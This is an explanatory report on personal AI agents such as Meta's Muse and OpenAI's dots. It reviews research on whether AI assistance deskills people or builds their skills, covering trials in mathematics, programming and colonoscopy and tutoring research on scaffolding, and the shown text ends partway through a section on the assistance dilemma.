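# Personal AI agents that build their users' skills

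## What is an AI agent that builds its user's skills?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on behalf of one person, such as writing code, sending email or managing money. That person is the agent's principal, a term lawyers and economists use for anyone who has a representative act in their place. Most personal agents do a task and hand back the result. An agent that builds its user's skills also gets the task done, but in a way that leaves the principal better able to do it alone. The idea owes a great deal to tutoring, but the agent faces a difficulty that tutors seldom do, because its principal has usually come to hand off a task rather than to learn.

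### Agents and principals

Unlike a chatbot, an agent takes action. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses email as an example. A chatbot helps with the wording, while an agent could in theory read a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it.

Such an agent is built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from huge quantities of it, connected to tools such as a web browser or a mailbox. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent works as a loop. At each step, the agent takes in the state of its surroundings, such as the user's request or the result of its last action, combines this with its memory, picks an action and updates its memory. A personalized agent also keeps an estimate of one user's preferences. The paper writes its behaviour as π(a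 | s, h, p), the probability of taking action a given the surroundings s, the memory h and the preferences p. The ideal agent picks the actions that earn the best feedback from that user, where feedback means satisfaction or agreement with what the user wanted. The formula has no separate term for what the user can do herself, so unless her preferences include learning, an agent could be ideal by this standard even if her skills declined.

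Two such products reached the public in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8 for people aged 18 and over, who message it in its own app or WhatsApp. According to Meta (2026), Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta's examples include selling a car for a higher price and turning a saved recipe video into a grocery list.

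OpenAI introduced its equivalent, called dots, on September 29, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, and the user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do on its own. Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) reports that a personal dot at first required a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. On December 2, OpenAI opened dots to its cheaper Plus plan. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

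Both companies' agents ask for the user's approval before sensitive steps. Muse checks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and US subscribers approve what their dots buy. This protects the user's authority over the agent, which is important, but does little to build her skills, because she can approve work that she could not have done herself and could not find a mistake in. The companies also do not advertise these agents as teachers. Meta describes Muse as "an agent that takes on more of the work" so that people can attend to other things.

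### Replacing, leaving and building

Suppose a woman owns a small kitchenware shop. Each month she asks her agent to read the accounts and forecast how much money the shop will have in the bank over the coming months. Tools like this already exist. Since October 2026, even non-paying ChatGPT users in the US have been able to connect their financial accounts and ask questions about them.

The arithmetic is easy. If the shop begins November with $14,000, receives $21,000 from customers and pays out $30,000, including a $6,000 tax bill, it will end the month with $5,000. The skill is in estimating those amounts, which requires knowing which customers pay late, how much Christmas stock to pay for before any of it sells, and that the tax is due in November. An owner who forgets the tax will expect to end the month with $11,000, and may spend money the shop doesn't have.

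An agent can treat this skill in three ways.

The agent can replace the shop owner's skill. It reads the accounts, makes the estimates and sends her a finished forecast with a warning about late November. If she used to make these forecasts herself, she now gets no practice and may lose the skill, which researchers call deskilling. If she has never made one, she may never acquire the skill, which is called never-skilling.

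An AI agent can leave its user's forecasting skill as it is. For a business owner, the agent might download the bank statements, match payments to invoices and put everything in a table, while she makes the forecasts as she always has. She saves some hours of clerical work.

The agent can instead build her skill. It prepares the same table but, before showing any forecast of its own, asks her what she thinks the balance will be at the end of November. She answers $11,000. The agent asks which bills come only a few times a year, and she finds the tax. The next month it asks fewer questions, and by spring she drafts the forecast alone while the agent checks it. She has had a correct forecast on time every month, and each has taken perhaps twenty minutes of her attention.

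Hofman, Goldstein and Rothschild (2023) make much the same distinction in *A Sports Analogy for Understanding Different Ways to Use AI*, drawing on their work at Microsoft Research. They compare AI tools to steroids, which raise performance now but leave the athlete worse off later; to good running shoes, which make a runner faster without lasting harm; and to a coach, who improves the runner. These are three separate things in sport, but they point out that with AI all three can be small variations on one technology. The shop owner's three agents could run on the same model and read the same accounts. The building agent differs from the replacing one mostly because she makes her estimate before she gets the answer.

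The labels also depend on which skill is meant. An agent that matches payments to invoices replaces the owner's bookkeeping but leaves her forecasting alone, and she may be delighted to give up the bookkeeping. Hofman and colleagues remark that society has let long division and the spelling of obscure words fade, presumably because nearly everyone has a calculator or spell-checker, and has used the time for other things. So "builds its user's skills" can't sensibly mean all of them, and the principal is the natural person to choose which ones.

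### Offloading, and what remains when the tool is gone

When an owner hands part of a job to her agent, she is doing what psychologists call cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines this as using physical action to change what a task requires a person to process, so that the task is less mentally demanding. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. With AI, the action may be no more than typing a request, and the person can offload nearly all of the task.

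All three of the shop owner's agents involve some offloading, which is not harmful in itself. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice through which a person acquires a skill. The owner loses nothing by handing over the fetching of bank statements, because it teaches her nothing about forecasting, but deciding when customers will pay is how she practises that skill. Older tools mostly took over storage and calculation, and Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that large reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' mathematics. Generative AI can also take over composing the thought. Margondai, Rader and colleagues treat the idea that this makes generative AI more harmful as a hypothesis, and the evidence for and against it needs its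 own section.

In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguished effects *with* a technology from effects *of* it. Effects with a technology are what people achieve while working in partnership with it. Effects of a technology are the changes, or "cognitive residue", that stay with people when they work without it. Salomon later illustrated the distinction with a metronome in *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*. A pianist may play more rhythmically while it ticks, but not necessarily after she switches it off.

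In terms of the shop:

- The effect with the agent is the quality of the forecast she produces using it, minus the quality of the one she would produce alone on the same day.
- The effect of the agent is how well she forecasts alone after some months of using it, minus how well she would forecast alone after the same months without it.

All three agents may have a large "effect with", which is the change in the user's performance while she uses the agent. They differ in the "effect of", which is the change in her own skill that remains afterwards. This is negative for the agent that replaces her skill, about zero for the one that leaves it unchanged, and positive for the one that builds it.

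The last term in the second definition is easy to overlook. In an invented example, a new owner would score 40 out of 100 on a forecasting test today. Without an agent, she would make clumsy forecasts for a year, learn from the surprises and reach 70. With the replacing agent, she would learn a little from reading its reports and reach 45. She would have improved, but the agent's effect would be minus 25. Never-skilling often follows this pattern, which a comparison with her earlier score would not reveal.

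Salomon and colleagues add that both kinds of effect depend on the person's "mindful engagement" in the partnership. This limits what any design can do. If the owner types in the first number that comes to mind just to get the agent's answer, she will learn very little from an agent that would teach a more willing person.

### Why the test leaves the AI out

Unaided performance is how well a person does a task with no AI available. This report uses it as the main measure of skill because a score achieved with AI available may partly reflect the AI's work.

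Work that she produces with the agent can't show whether her own skill has improved. If the agent can make a good forecast by itself, the forecast will be good whether or not she understands it. If the company behind the agent releases a better model, her forecasts will improve over the year without any gain in her own skill. Riva and colleagues give the example of a strategy document, which may look equally original and useful whether its author reworked the AI's proposals at length or accepted the first one. They note that research on learning had shown, even before generative AI, that performance during practice is an unreliable sign of learning, because conditions that raise it at the time can harm what people retain. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) reports that undergraduates wrote better feedback on each other's work with AI assistance,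 but the improvement diminished when the assistance stopped. *Agentivism* (2026), which proposes a theory of learning with AI, distinguishes "assisted performance" from "durable human capability", the kind a learner can still explain, adapt or transfer later with less of the same support.

Taking the AI away doesn't quite show whether it has changed its user's skills, though, because anyone who loses a useful tool does worse for a while. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) warns that a fall in performance after the AI's removal is not, by itself, evidence that using it damaged the person's competence. If the owner's agent breaks down and her forecast that day is worse than last month's, we learn only that the agent was helping. To find out whether her skills have changed, we have to compare her unaided work with the unaided work of similar people who never had the agent.

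The choice of task also matters. Asking the owner to repeat November's forecast would test her memory. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) measures what educational researchers call near transfer, which is unaided work on new tasks similar to the ones people practised. For the owner, that would be a forecast for a month she hasn't seen. Far transfer would be success in a very different domain, which is much harder.

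The timing of the test also matters. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, a randomized experiment from 2026, gave some participants an AI assistant for a task and then tested everyone without it. Part of the gain carried over, and prior use of the AI did no detectable harm. But the follow-up period was short, and the paper classes the result as short-run performance rather than durable skill. Studies that find harm call for the same caution. Riva and colleagues observe that when researchers withdraw an assistant and test people immediately, a drop in performance may partly reflect lost motivation or the sudden change in conditions.

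The combined output of a person and an agent can't show whether the agent builds the person's skill, even if the agent will nearly always be there. Salomon and colleagues describe two views, one stressing the improved performance of person and machine together and the other stressing what the person retains afterwards. For many purposes the joint performance is what matters, and the shop's bank doesn't care who made the forecast. That performance also depends partly on the person, because somebody has to notice when the agent has left out the tax bill. Riva and colleagues count spotting an error without an AI's prompting among the individual's own abilities. Directing and checking an AI is a distinct skill that may grow while unaided performance shrinks, so the two need separate measurements.

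*ComBodied Agents* (2026) comes close to making this a standard. Its proposed measures include whether repeated support maintains or improves the user's skills and ability to do tasks without the agent. It accepts that an agent that meets the standard may sometimes work more slowly.

### Randomized trials and effect sizes

An agent's effect on a person is the difference between how they do over a year with it and how they would have done over the same year without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so a randomized trial uses chance to decide who receives the tool. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else, so a later difference too large to be easily explained by luck can be attributed to the tool. A survey can't separate the tool's effect from differences that already existed between users. If heavy AI users turn out to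 be worse forecasters, the AI may have weakened their skills, or weak forecasters may have used it more often.

A trial's results depend on what the comparison group did. An agent that teaches a little may look good compared with one that does all the work, yet be worse for users' skills than having no agent.

To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, researchers commonly report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, less educated participants seemed to keep more of their gain than highly educated ones, but the p-value was 0.398. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40 percent of the time, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the difference is real.

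Ten points on one study's test may be a much bigger difference than ten points on another's. To compare studies, researchers calculate an effect size by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Riva and colleagues cite a trial in which 52 software developers learned a new programming library. On a later quiz, those who had worked with AI averaged about 50 percent and those who had worked without it averaged 67 percent. The effect size was 0.74 SD, so one SD was roughly 23 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average developer in the group without AI did better than about 77 percent of the group with it. In another study they cite, access to ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates' unaided scores by 0.27 SD, which would put the average student who had access above about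 61 percent of those who didn't.

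## Does letting an AI do the work weaken people's skills?

Letting an AI do the work often weakens people's skills while they are still learning, at least when the AI does the part that would have taught them. In several randomized trials, learners who could get finished answers from an AI did worse once they no longer had it than learners who had worked alone. In some trials, however, people learned more with an AI than without one. There is much less evidence about experts. One study suggests that using AI weakened a skill experienced doctors already had, but its critics have other explanations.

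### Practising mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, the teacher went over a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops.

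The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some had their textbooks and notes. Others had a chat program that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and behaved much like ChatGPT. The rest had a guardrailed tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints and withhold answers. Those instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

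Both AI tools raised practice scores substantially. On a scale of 0 to 100, students without AI averaged 28. The chat program added about 14 points (48 percent), and the guardrailed tutor added about 36 (127 percent). On the exam, students who had practised without AI averaged 32. Those who had practised with the chat program scored about 5 points lower (17 percent, or roughly 0.2 SD), while those who had used the guardrailed tutor scored about the same as students who had practised without AI. Later trials have tested whether other guardrailed tutors can produce better results than practice without AI.

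Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chat program as a "crutch" and so did too little of the thinking themselves. The program's mistakes don't seem to explain the harm, though it was often wrong. Students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it that message ten times for each problem, the reply was right only 51 percent of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, they matched each practice problem to its counterpart on the exam. Students did much worse in practice on problems that the program tended to get wrong, but its error rate had little connection with their exam scores.

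The students who used the chat program did not realize they had learned less, and those who used the guardrailed tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. The experiment has two main weaknesses. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment didn't measure what the students remembered a month later. The guardrailed tutor also differed from the chat program in two ways, because it withheld answers and had the correct ones to work from, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

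### Writing code

Programming is a useful test because an AI can do the entire task, so the person only has to accept the result. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial of 52 software developers who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Developers with the assistant averaged about 50 percent on the quiz, and the others averaged about 67 percent.

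On average, the assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. The developers without it ran into more errors and had to fix them. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the developers who had the assistant into six ways of using it.

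| How they used the assistant | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
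| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the average developer without AI, and took only a few minutes longer than those who had the AI do everything. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the groups were tiny and the developers chose their own way of working. The more curious or able ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came immediately after the tasks, so it didn't test longer-term retention.

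Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed the results of 55 undergraduates who solved three introductory C programming problems with either ChatGPT-4.5 or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group's code scored 89 percent and the web search group's 69 percent. When the students answered questions about the work from memory, the ChatGPT group scored 41 percent and the web search group 53 percent. On a second test 48 hours later, the scores were 39 and 52 percent, so the gap stayed about the same. Some of the questions were about details of the students' own solutions, and people remember code better if they wrote it, so the result reflects memory of one assignment as well as knowledge of programming.

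These assistants answered questions, whereas a personal agent does the work. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, compared the two kinds of help. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a variation of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some had a GPT-4.1 agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic pieces of code, so they had to write or adapt it themselves. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own page without seeing its full code. Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

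The agent users finished sooner and their pages met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 SD lower on the questions. They were only slightly better at adding features, even though they started from better code, and they did worse than the other group once the researchers adjusted for the quality of that code. The agent also hid differences in skill, since novices who used it turned in pages as accurate as the experts' but understood them less.

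About 79 percent of the prompts to the agent copied the task's requirements. Students who approved the agent's edits file by file answered 78 percent of the questions correctly, against 62 percent for those who accepted edits automatically, though the first group also knew more to begin with. Even the file-by-file group scored below the chatbot users' average. So the approval steps in Muse and dots are unlikely to teach as much as doing the work.

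Students who used the agent recognized that they understood their code less well, but they still preferred the agent, as did students who had used the chatbot. Asked which tool they would want for new tasks, students gave the agent an average of 3.9 out of 5, the chatbot 2.7, and being able to switch between them 4.1. One wondered why anyone should learn all this "when the AI can build it out for you". Hamsa Bastani, who led the Turkish study, described something similar among students training for a game with AI help on demand. According to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, they knew that relying on the help would hurt their learning but used it anyway when they faced a difficult position, and the difference in performance was still there weeks after the training ended.

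The web page experiment measured students' understanding of one piece of work, which is narrower than skill. A student who can't explain her tic-tac-toe page may be as good at programming as she was before she made it. The chatbot was also unusually strict, so the result is better evidence about the value of writing code than about the effects of ordinary chatbots.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which each person worked both ways, so the results can't be due to one group being more able than the other. The 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short program alone and another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them. They found 88.5 percent of the errors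 in code they had written themselves, 80 percent in code they had produced with AI and 67 percent in code they had never seen. Each error took them an estimated 33, 42 and 87 seconds, respectively.

Using the AI cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to under 15, and searching the code for errors took only 30 seconds longer, so the AI saved time overall. But each task involved writing a single function, and several participants expected the difference in understanding to grow with the size of the program. The AI, a version of Qwen3-32B that the researchers ran on their own hardware for privacy, was also far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

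### Giving up sooner

An AI can also affect how hard people try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults, most of whom could already do the kind of task involved. Participants could get an answer from GPT-5 by typing "answer?". In the mathematics experiments, the researchers gave GPT-5 the solution to every problem beforehand, so its mistakes can't explain the results.

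In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and those using an AI assistant lost access to it without warning for the last three. They solved 57 percent of these three, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more of them, 20 percent against 11 percent. Wrong answers carried no penalty and everyone received the same pay, so a skip meant that the person had chosen not to try.

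That experiment had a flawed filter for excluding people who couldn't do fractions at all. It dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass by copying its answers, while those without it could not. The second experiment used a short test taken without AI as the filter, and the difference shrank to 71 percent for the AI group against 77 percent for the others, or 0.2 standard deviations. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, which used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, the AI group answered 76 percent correctly and skipped 8 percent, while the others answered 89 percent correctly and skipped 1 percent.

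In each experiment, the extra skipping is about half the size of the gap in correct answers. Up to half of the gap may therefore come from people being less willing to try. That seems plausible, since adults are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds changes how long people think a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. Their experiments did not test either explanation.

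Results seemed to depend strongly on what people asked the assistant for. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those with the assistant said they had mostly used it to get answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, almost the same share as people with no AI, and those who ignored the assistant solved 89 percent. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but that was on only three easy problems, and people who ask for answers may be less interested from the start.

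The study's main weakness is that the final problems came immediately after the AI was removed, so part of the drop may be a temporary reaction to losing it. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days.

### Three years of homework

These experiments lasted hours, whereas students have had ChatGPT since late 2022. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for its effects in the records of ALEKS, a mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and answer within seconds, with graph problems, which are much harder to hand to a chatbot because the student must read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. Changes in the students, the courses or the platform should affect both types, so a change in word problems alone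 suggests that AI is the cause.

After ChatGPT's release, college students spent less and less time on word problems relative to graph problems, and the difference reached 26.9 percent after eleven quarters. It was 31.3 percent among high-school students and 9 percent among middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. On placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

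They also seem to have learned less. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 60 percent of word problems right, this drop would take them to about 53 percent. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 percent, as one would expect if students were using AI to answer.

The researchers had no direct record of who used AI. Their estimate for learning is imprecise because it rests on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. The study times and test results come from separate sets of records, so the researchers can't tell whether the students who rushed their homework were the ones who later got the answers wrong. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which makes ALEKS. But the pattern matches the Turkish experiment, and it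 comes from students studying in their usual way.

### Skills people already have

Nearly all of this evidence concerns never-skilling, or something close to it, because the people studied were learning or practising. The best-known evidence for deskilling comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of this skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

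*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors at four centres in Poland performed without AI after the centres introduced software that points out possible growths on the screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. Chance alone would seldom produce a fall that large. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the software.

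However, the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Margondai and colleagues object that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of their searching. They add that neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though both should have fallen if the doctors had become worse at seeing them.

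Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill that took years to build. The doctors may have kept their ability but paid less attention because they had grown used to the software's help. Researchers could test this by checking whether the doctors' detection rate recovered after a few weeks without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a later commentary on research by Okumura and colleagues, describes the evidence on this kind of software as a reassuring signal. The Polish result is a reason to keep checking doctors' unaided work, but it doesn't establish that AI has made them less skilled.

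Pilots have flown with autopilots for decades. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and others, which found that automation left pilots' hand-flying skills largely intact but did more harm to their thinking skills, such as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot. GPS may have a similar effect on navigation skills. Habitual GPS users have weaker spatial memory, and it declined more steeply over three years, although people with a poor sense of direction probably also use GPS more.

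If the pilots are a good guide, an unused skill fades unevenly. The shop owner whose agent made her forecasts for several years might still be able to fill in a spreadsheet but no longer think to ask whether a tax bill was due.

### Tools that left skills intact

Earlier fears about labour-saving tools have often proved wrong. Hembree and Dessart reviewed 79 classroom studies of calculators in 1986, and Ellington reviewed another 54 in 2003. Both reviews found gains in carrying out operations and solving problems. These are averages over classes in which teachers decided when students used calculators, which is very different from a teenager using a chatbot unsupervised.

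Some workers have also learned from generative AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-service workers whose AI assistant suggested replies to customers. The workers resolved about 15 percent more problems with its help. They kept their gains when the software failed and they had to work without it, which suggests that they had learned some of what the assistant was showing them.

The clearest experiment in AI's favour comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026). In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, they gave 210 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay on it. Half could use AI, including ordinary ChatGPT (GPT-4o) with no guardrails. On tests without AI, that half scored 0.25 SD higher than the other half straight afterwards and 0.27 SD higher about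 a week later.

About 69 percent of the students who were free to use AI did so. When asked what for, 44 percent mentioned explanations of difficult concepts, 23 percent summaries of readings and only 16 percent drafts of their answers. Students who were free to use AI spent no more time on the task than the others, but they spent 10 percent less of that time drafting and more of it reading and searching. They were more likely to break the rules during the test, and cheating may account for some of their higher scores. Contractor and Reyes caution that students who use AI to save time on other kinds of work could still learn less overall.

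Other experiments have found no lasting effect either way. Bergh and Vassar cite a trial in which AI improved the code that Python beginners wrote but made no significant difference to what they remembered, either immediately or a week later. Shen and Tamkin mention a study in which consultants without technical training could do data science tasks with AI but not once it was taken away. The study's researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which adds strength only while a person is wearing it.

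### Which part of the work people hand over

These findings are compatible if we distinguish uses of AI by which part of the work people handed over. A calculator does the arithmetic in a word problem, but the pupil still has to work out which numbers to multiply. The customer-service workers could read a suggested reply, but they still had to understand the customer's problem, decide whether the suggestion fitted and see whether it worked. Most of the Middlebury students still did their own writing. By contrast, the Turkish students who asked "What is the answer?" and the developers who pasted in finished code had the AI do what they were later tested on. The Polish doctors still steered the camera, but the software did some of the noticing for them, and that skill seemed to get worse.

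On this account, the harm comes mostly from answer offloading, which means asking an AI for the complete solution, rather than from using AI as such. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Only two of these experiments randomly assigned people to an AI that would give them the solution or one that would not. In the Turkish experiment, the guardrailed tutor also had the correct solutions to work from, and the web page experiment tested students' understanding of their own code rather than their programming skill. The other trials compared ways of using AI that people had chosen for themselves. The two developers with the highest quiz scores let the AI write their code and then asked about it until they understood it, so perhaps what matters is whether a person does the thinking at some point, even if the AI writes first.

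The kind of test may also explain some of the disagreement. The Middlebury students answered multiple-choice questions about a subject that was new to them, and a chatbot is good at explaining facts. The mathematics students had to carry out a procedure, which takes practice.

People's intentions also seem to matter. Oertel and colleagues describe experiments by Grinschgl and others, with 172 participants each, in which people who offloaded more of a task did better at it but worse on a surprise memory test. The harm to memory almost vanished when participants knew about the test in advance, even though they still had to offload. The Middlebury students knew they would be tested, and correct answers earned them tickets in a cash lottery. The students who built web pages did not know that anyone would ask about their code. Like them, someone who gives a job to a personal agent usually expects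 no test and has no particular reason to pay attention.

### Short studies and older models

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour and tested people the same day. The exceptions include the programming students' recall test after 48 hours, the gain at Middlebury after one week and the three months of colonoscopies. The ALEKS records run for years, but they can't show what any one student did with AI. Nobody has yet followed people for a year after they gave a whole area of their work to a personal agent, so estimates of the effect still depend on models of how skills fade.

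Many of the studies also used older models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Their results may still apply to newer ones. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found that ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 did not differ significantly in their effect on learning, although the step between those two is small compared with the progress since. A better model also makes fewer mistakes, which is a drawback for learning, because errors gave some of the developers their practice. The assistant in the fractions experiments had every solution in advance, so no future model could be more accurate, yet people who used it still did worse afterwards.

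Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a greater loss of knowledge than the chat assistant in their trial did. Some developers in the trial spent minutes rereading the task and rewording their questions before they asked the assistant anything, and that time may have taught them something. Users don't have to write those questions for an agent that already has the files, the accounts and a standing instruction.

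## How do good tutors build skill, and when do they stop helping?

Good tutors let learners do as much of a task as they can, help with the part they can't do yet, and withdraw the help as they improve. An agent that builds its user's skills would have to do the same. Tutoring works, but its effects are much smaller than its most famous study suggested. Researchers know less about exactly when a tutor should help or stop helping, and when others repeated the experiment that seemed to settle the question, they did not get the same result.

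### Scaffolding and fading

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, described how a tutor helped 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks. The tutor let the children do what they could on their own, helped with words at first, and helped with the building only when words weren't enough. Wood and colleagues called this scaffolding, which means temporary help that lets a learner do a task slightly beyond their present ability.

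They listed six things such a tutor does. The tutor wins the child's interest, simplifies the task, keeps the child working towards the goal, points out how the child's attempt differs from a correct one, limits frustration and demonstrates. Hendrick notes in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that half of these concern motivation, which people who use the idea today often forget.

Teachers usually explain scaffolding alongside the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which is the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with an adult's guidance or with more capable peers. Wood and colleagues didn't cite him. According to Hendrick, educators joined the two ideas after *Mind in Society*, a collection of Vygotsky's writings, appeared in English in 1978. The ideas fit together well because help is only worth giving inside the zone. Hints about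 tax don't help a shop owner who already forecasts well, or one who can't read a bank statement and so won't understand them.

David Wood and two other colleagues later turned the tutor's behaviour into a rule that help should be contingent on how the learner is doing. After a failure the tutor takes more control, for instance by moving from a general prompt to a specific one and then to a demonstration, and after a success the tutor takes less. Help can therefore rise and fall many times in an hour, but over weeks or months it should decrease until the learner does the whole task alone, a process called fading.

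### The experiment behind the rule

Some early evidence for adjusting help came from watching tutors at work. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which young children learned most from tutors who gave just enough information for the child to carry on. Three tutors mostly showed the child the whole solution and asked the child to copy it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". But nobody assigned the tutors these methods. It is easier to give a little help at a time to a child who is doing well, so the tutors' methods may have been as much a result of how well the children were doing as a cause of it.

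In 1978, Wood's team ran an experiment with 32 children. Each child learned the block task in one of four ways: by demonstration, by spoken instruction, by a mixture of the two that ignored how the child was doing, or by contingent help. The children who received contingent help later did far better on their own. Hendrick gives the effects as 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations, so the average child in that group would have beaten nearly every child in the others. Effects that large are rare in teaching, and each group had only eight children.

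*What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) reports the first direct replication of the experiment, more than 40 years after the original. The researchers published their plan beforehand and tested 285 three-year-olds. Their tutors followed the contingent rule 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent in the original. Children who received contingent help did no better on their own afterwards than the other children. Hendrick adds that the other three groups performed much as they had in 1978. Only the original contingent group stood out, because its eight children, who may simply have been keen, had attempted the task unusually often.

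In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit says scaffolding depends on timing, dosing and fine-tuning, which a simple step-by-step rule leaves out. She doesn't conclude that scaffolding is useless. She also told Hendrick that many of the three-year-olds lost attention. About 25 years after his experiment, Wood wrote that he no longer thought anyone could say in advance how long to let a learner struggle.

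The new result comes from toddlers solving a block puzzle, so it doesn't show that contingent help would fail for adults doing their monthly accounts. But it does mean that a designer can't justify an agent by saying that it gives more help after failure and less after success, and would need to test the agent in its own trial.

### Too much help and too little

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University named Wood's question of when to give help and when to withhold it the "assistance dilemma". They had spent years working on Cognitive Tutors, school software that coaches students through math problems step by step. Help saves time and lets a stuck student continue, but it also takes away a chance to work something out. Without help, the student gets practice but may spend an hour repeating the same error or give up.

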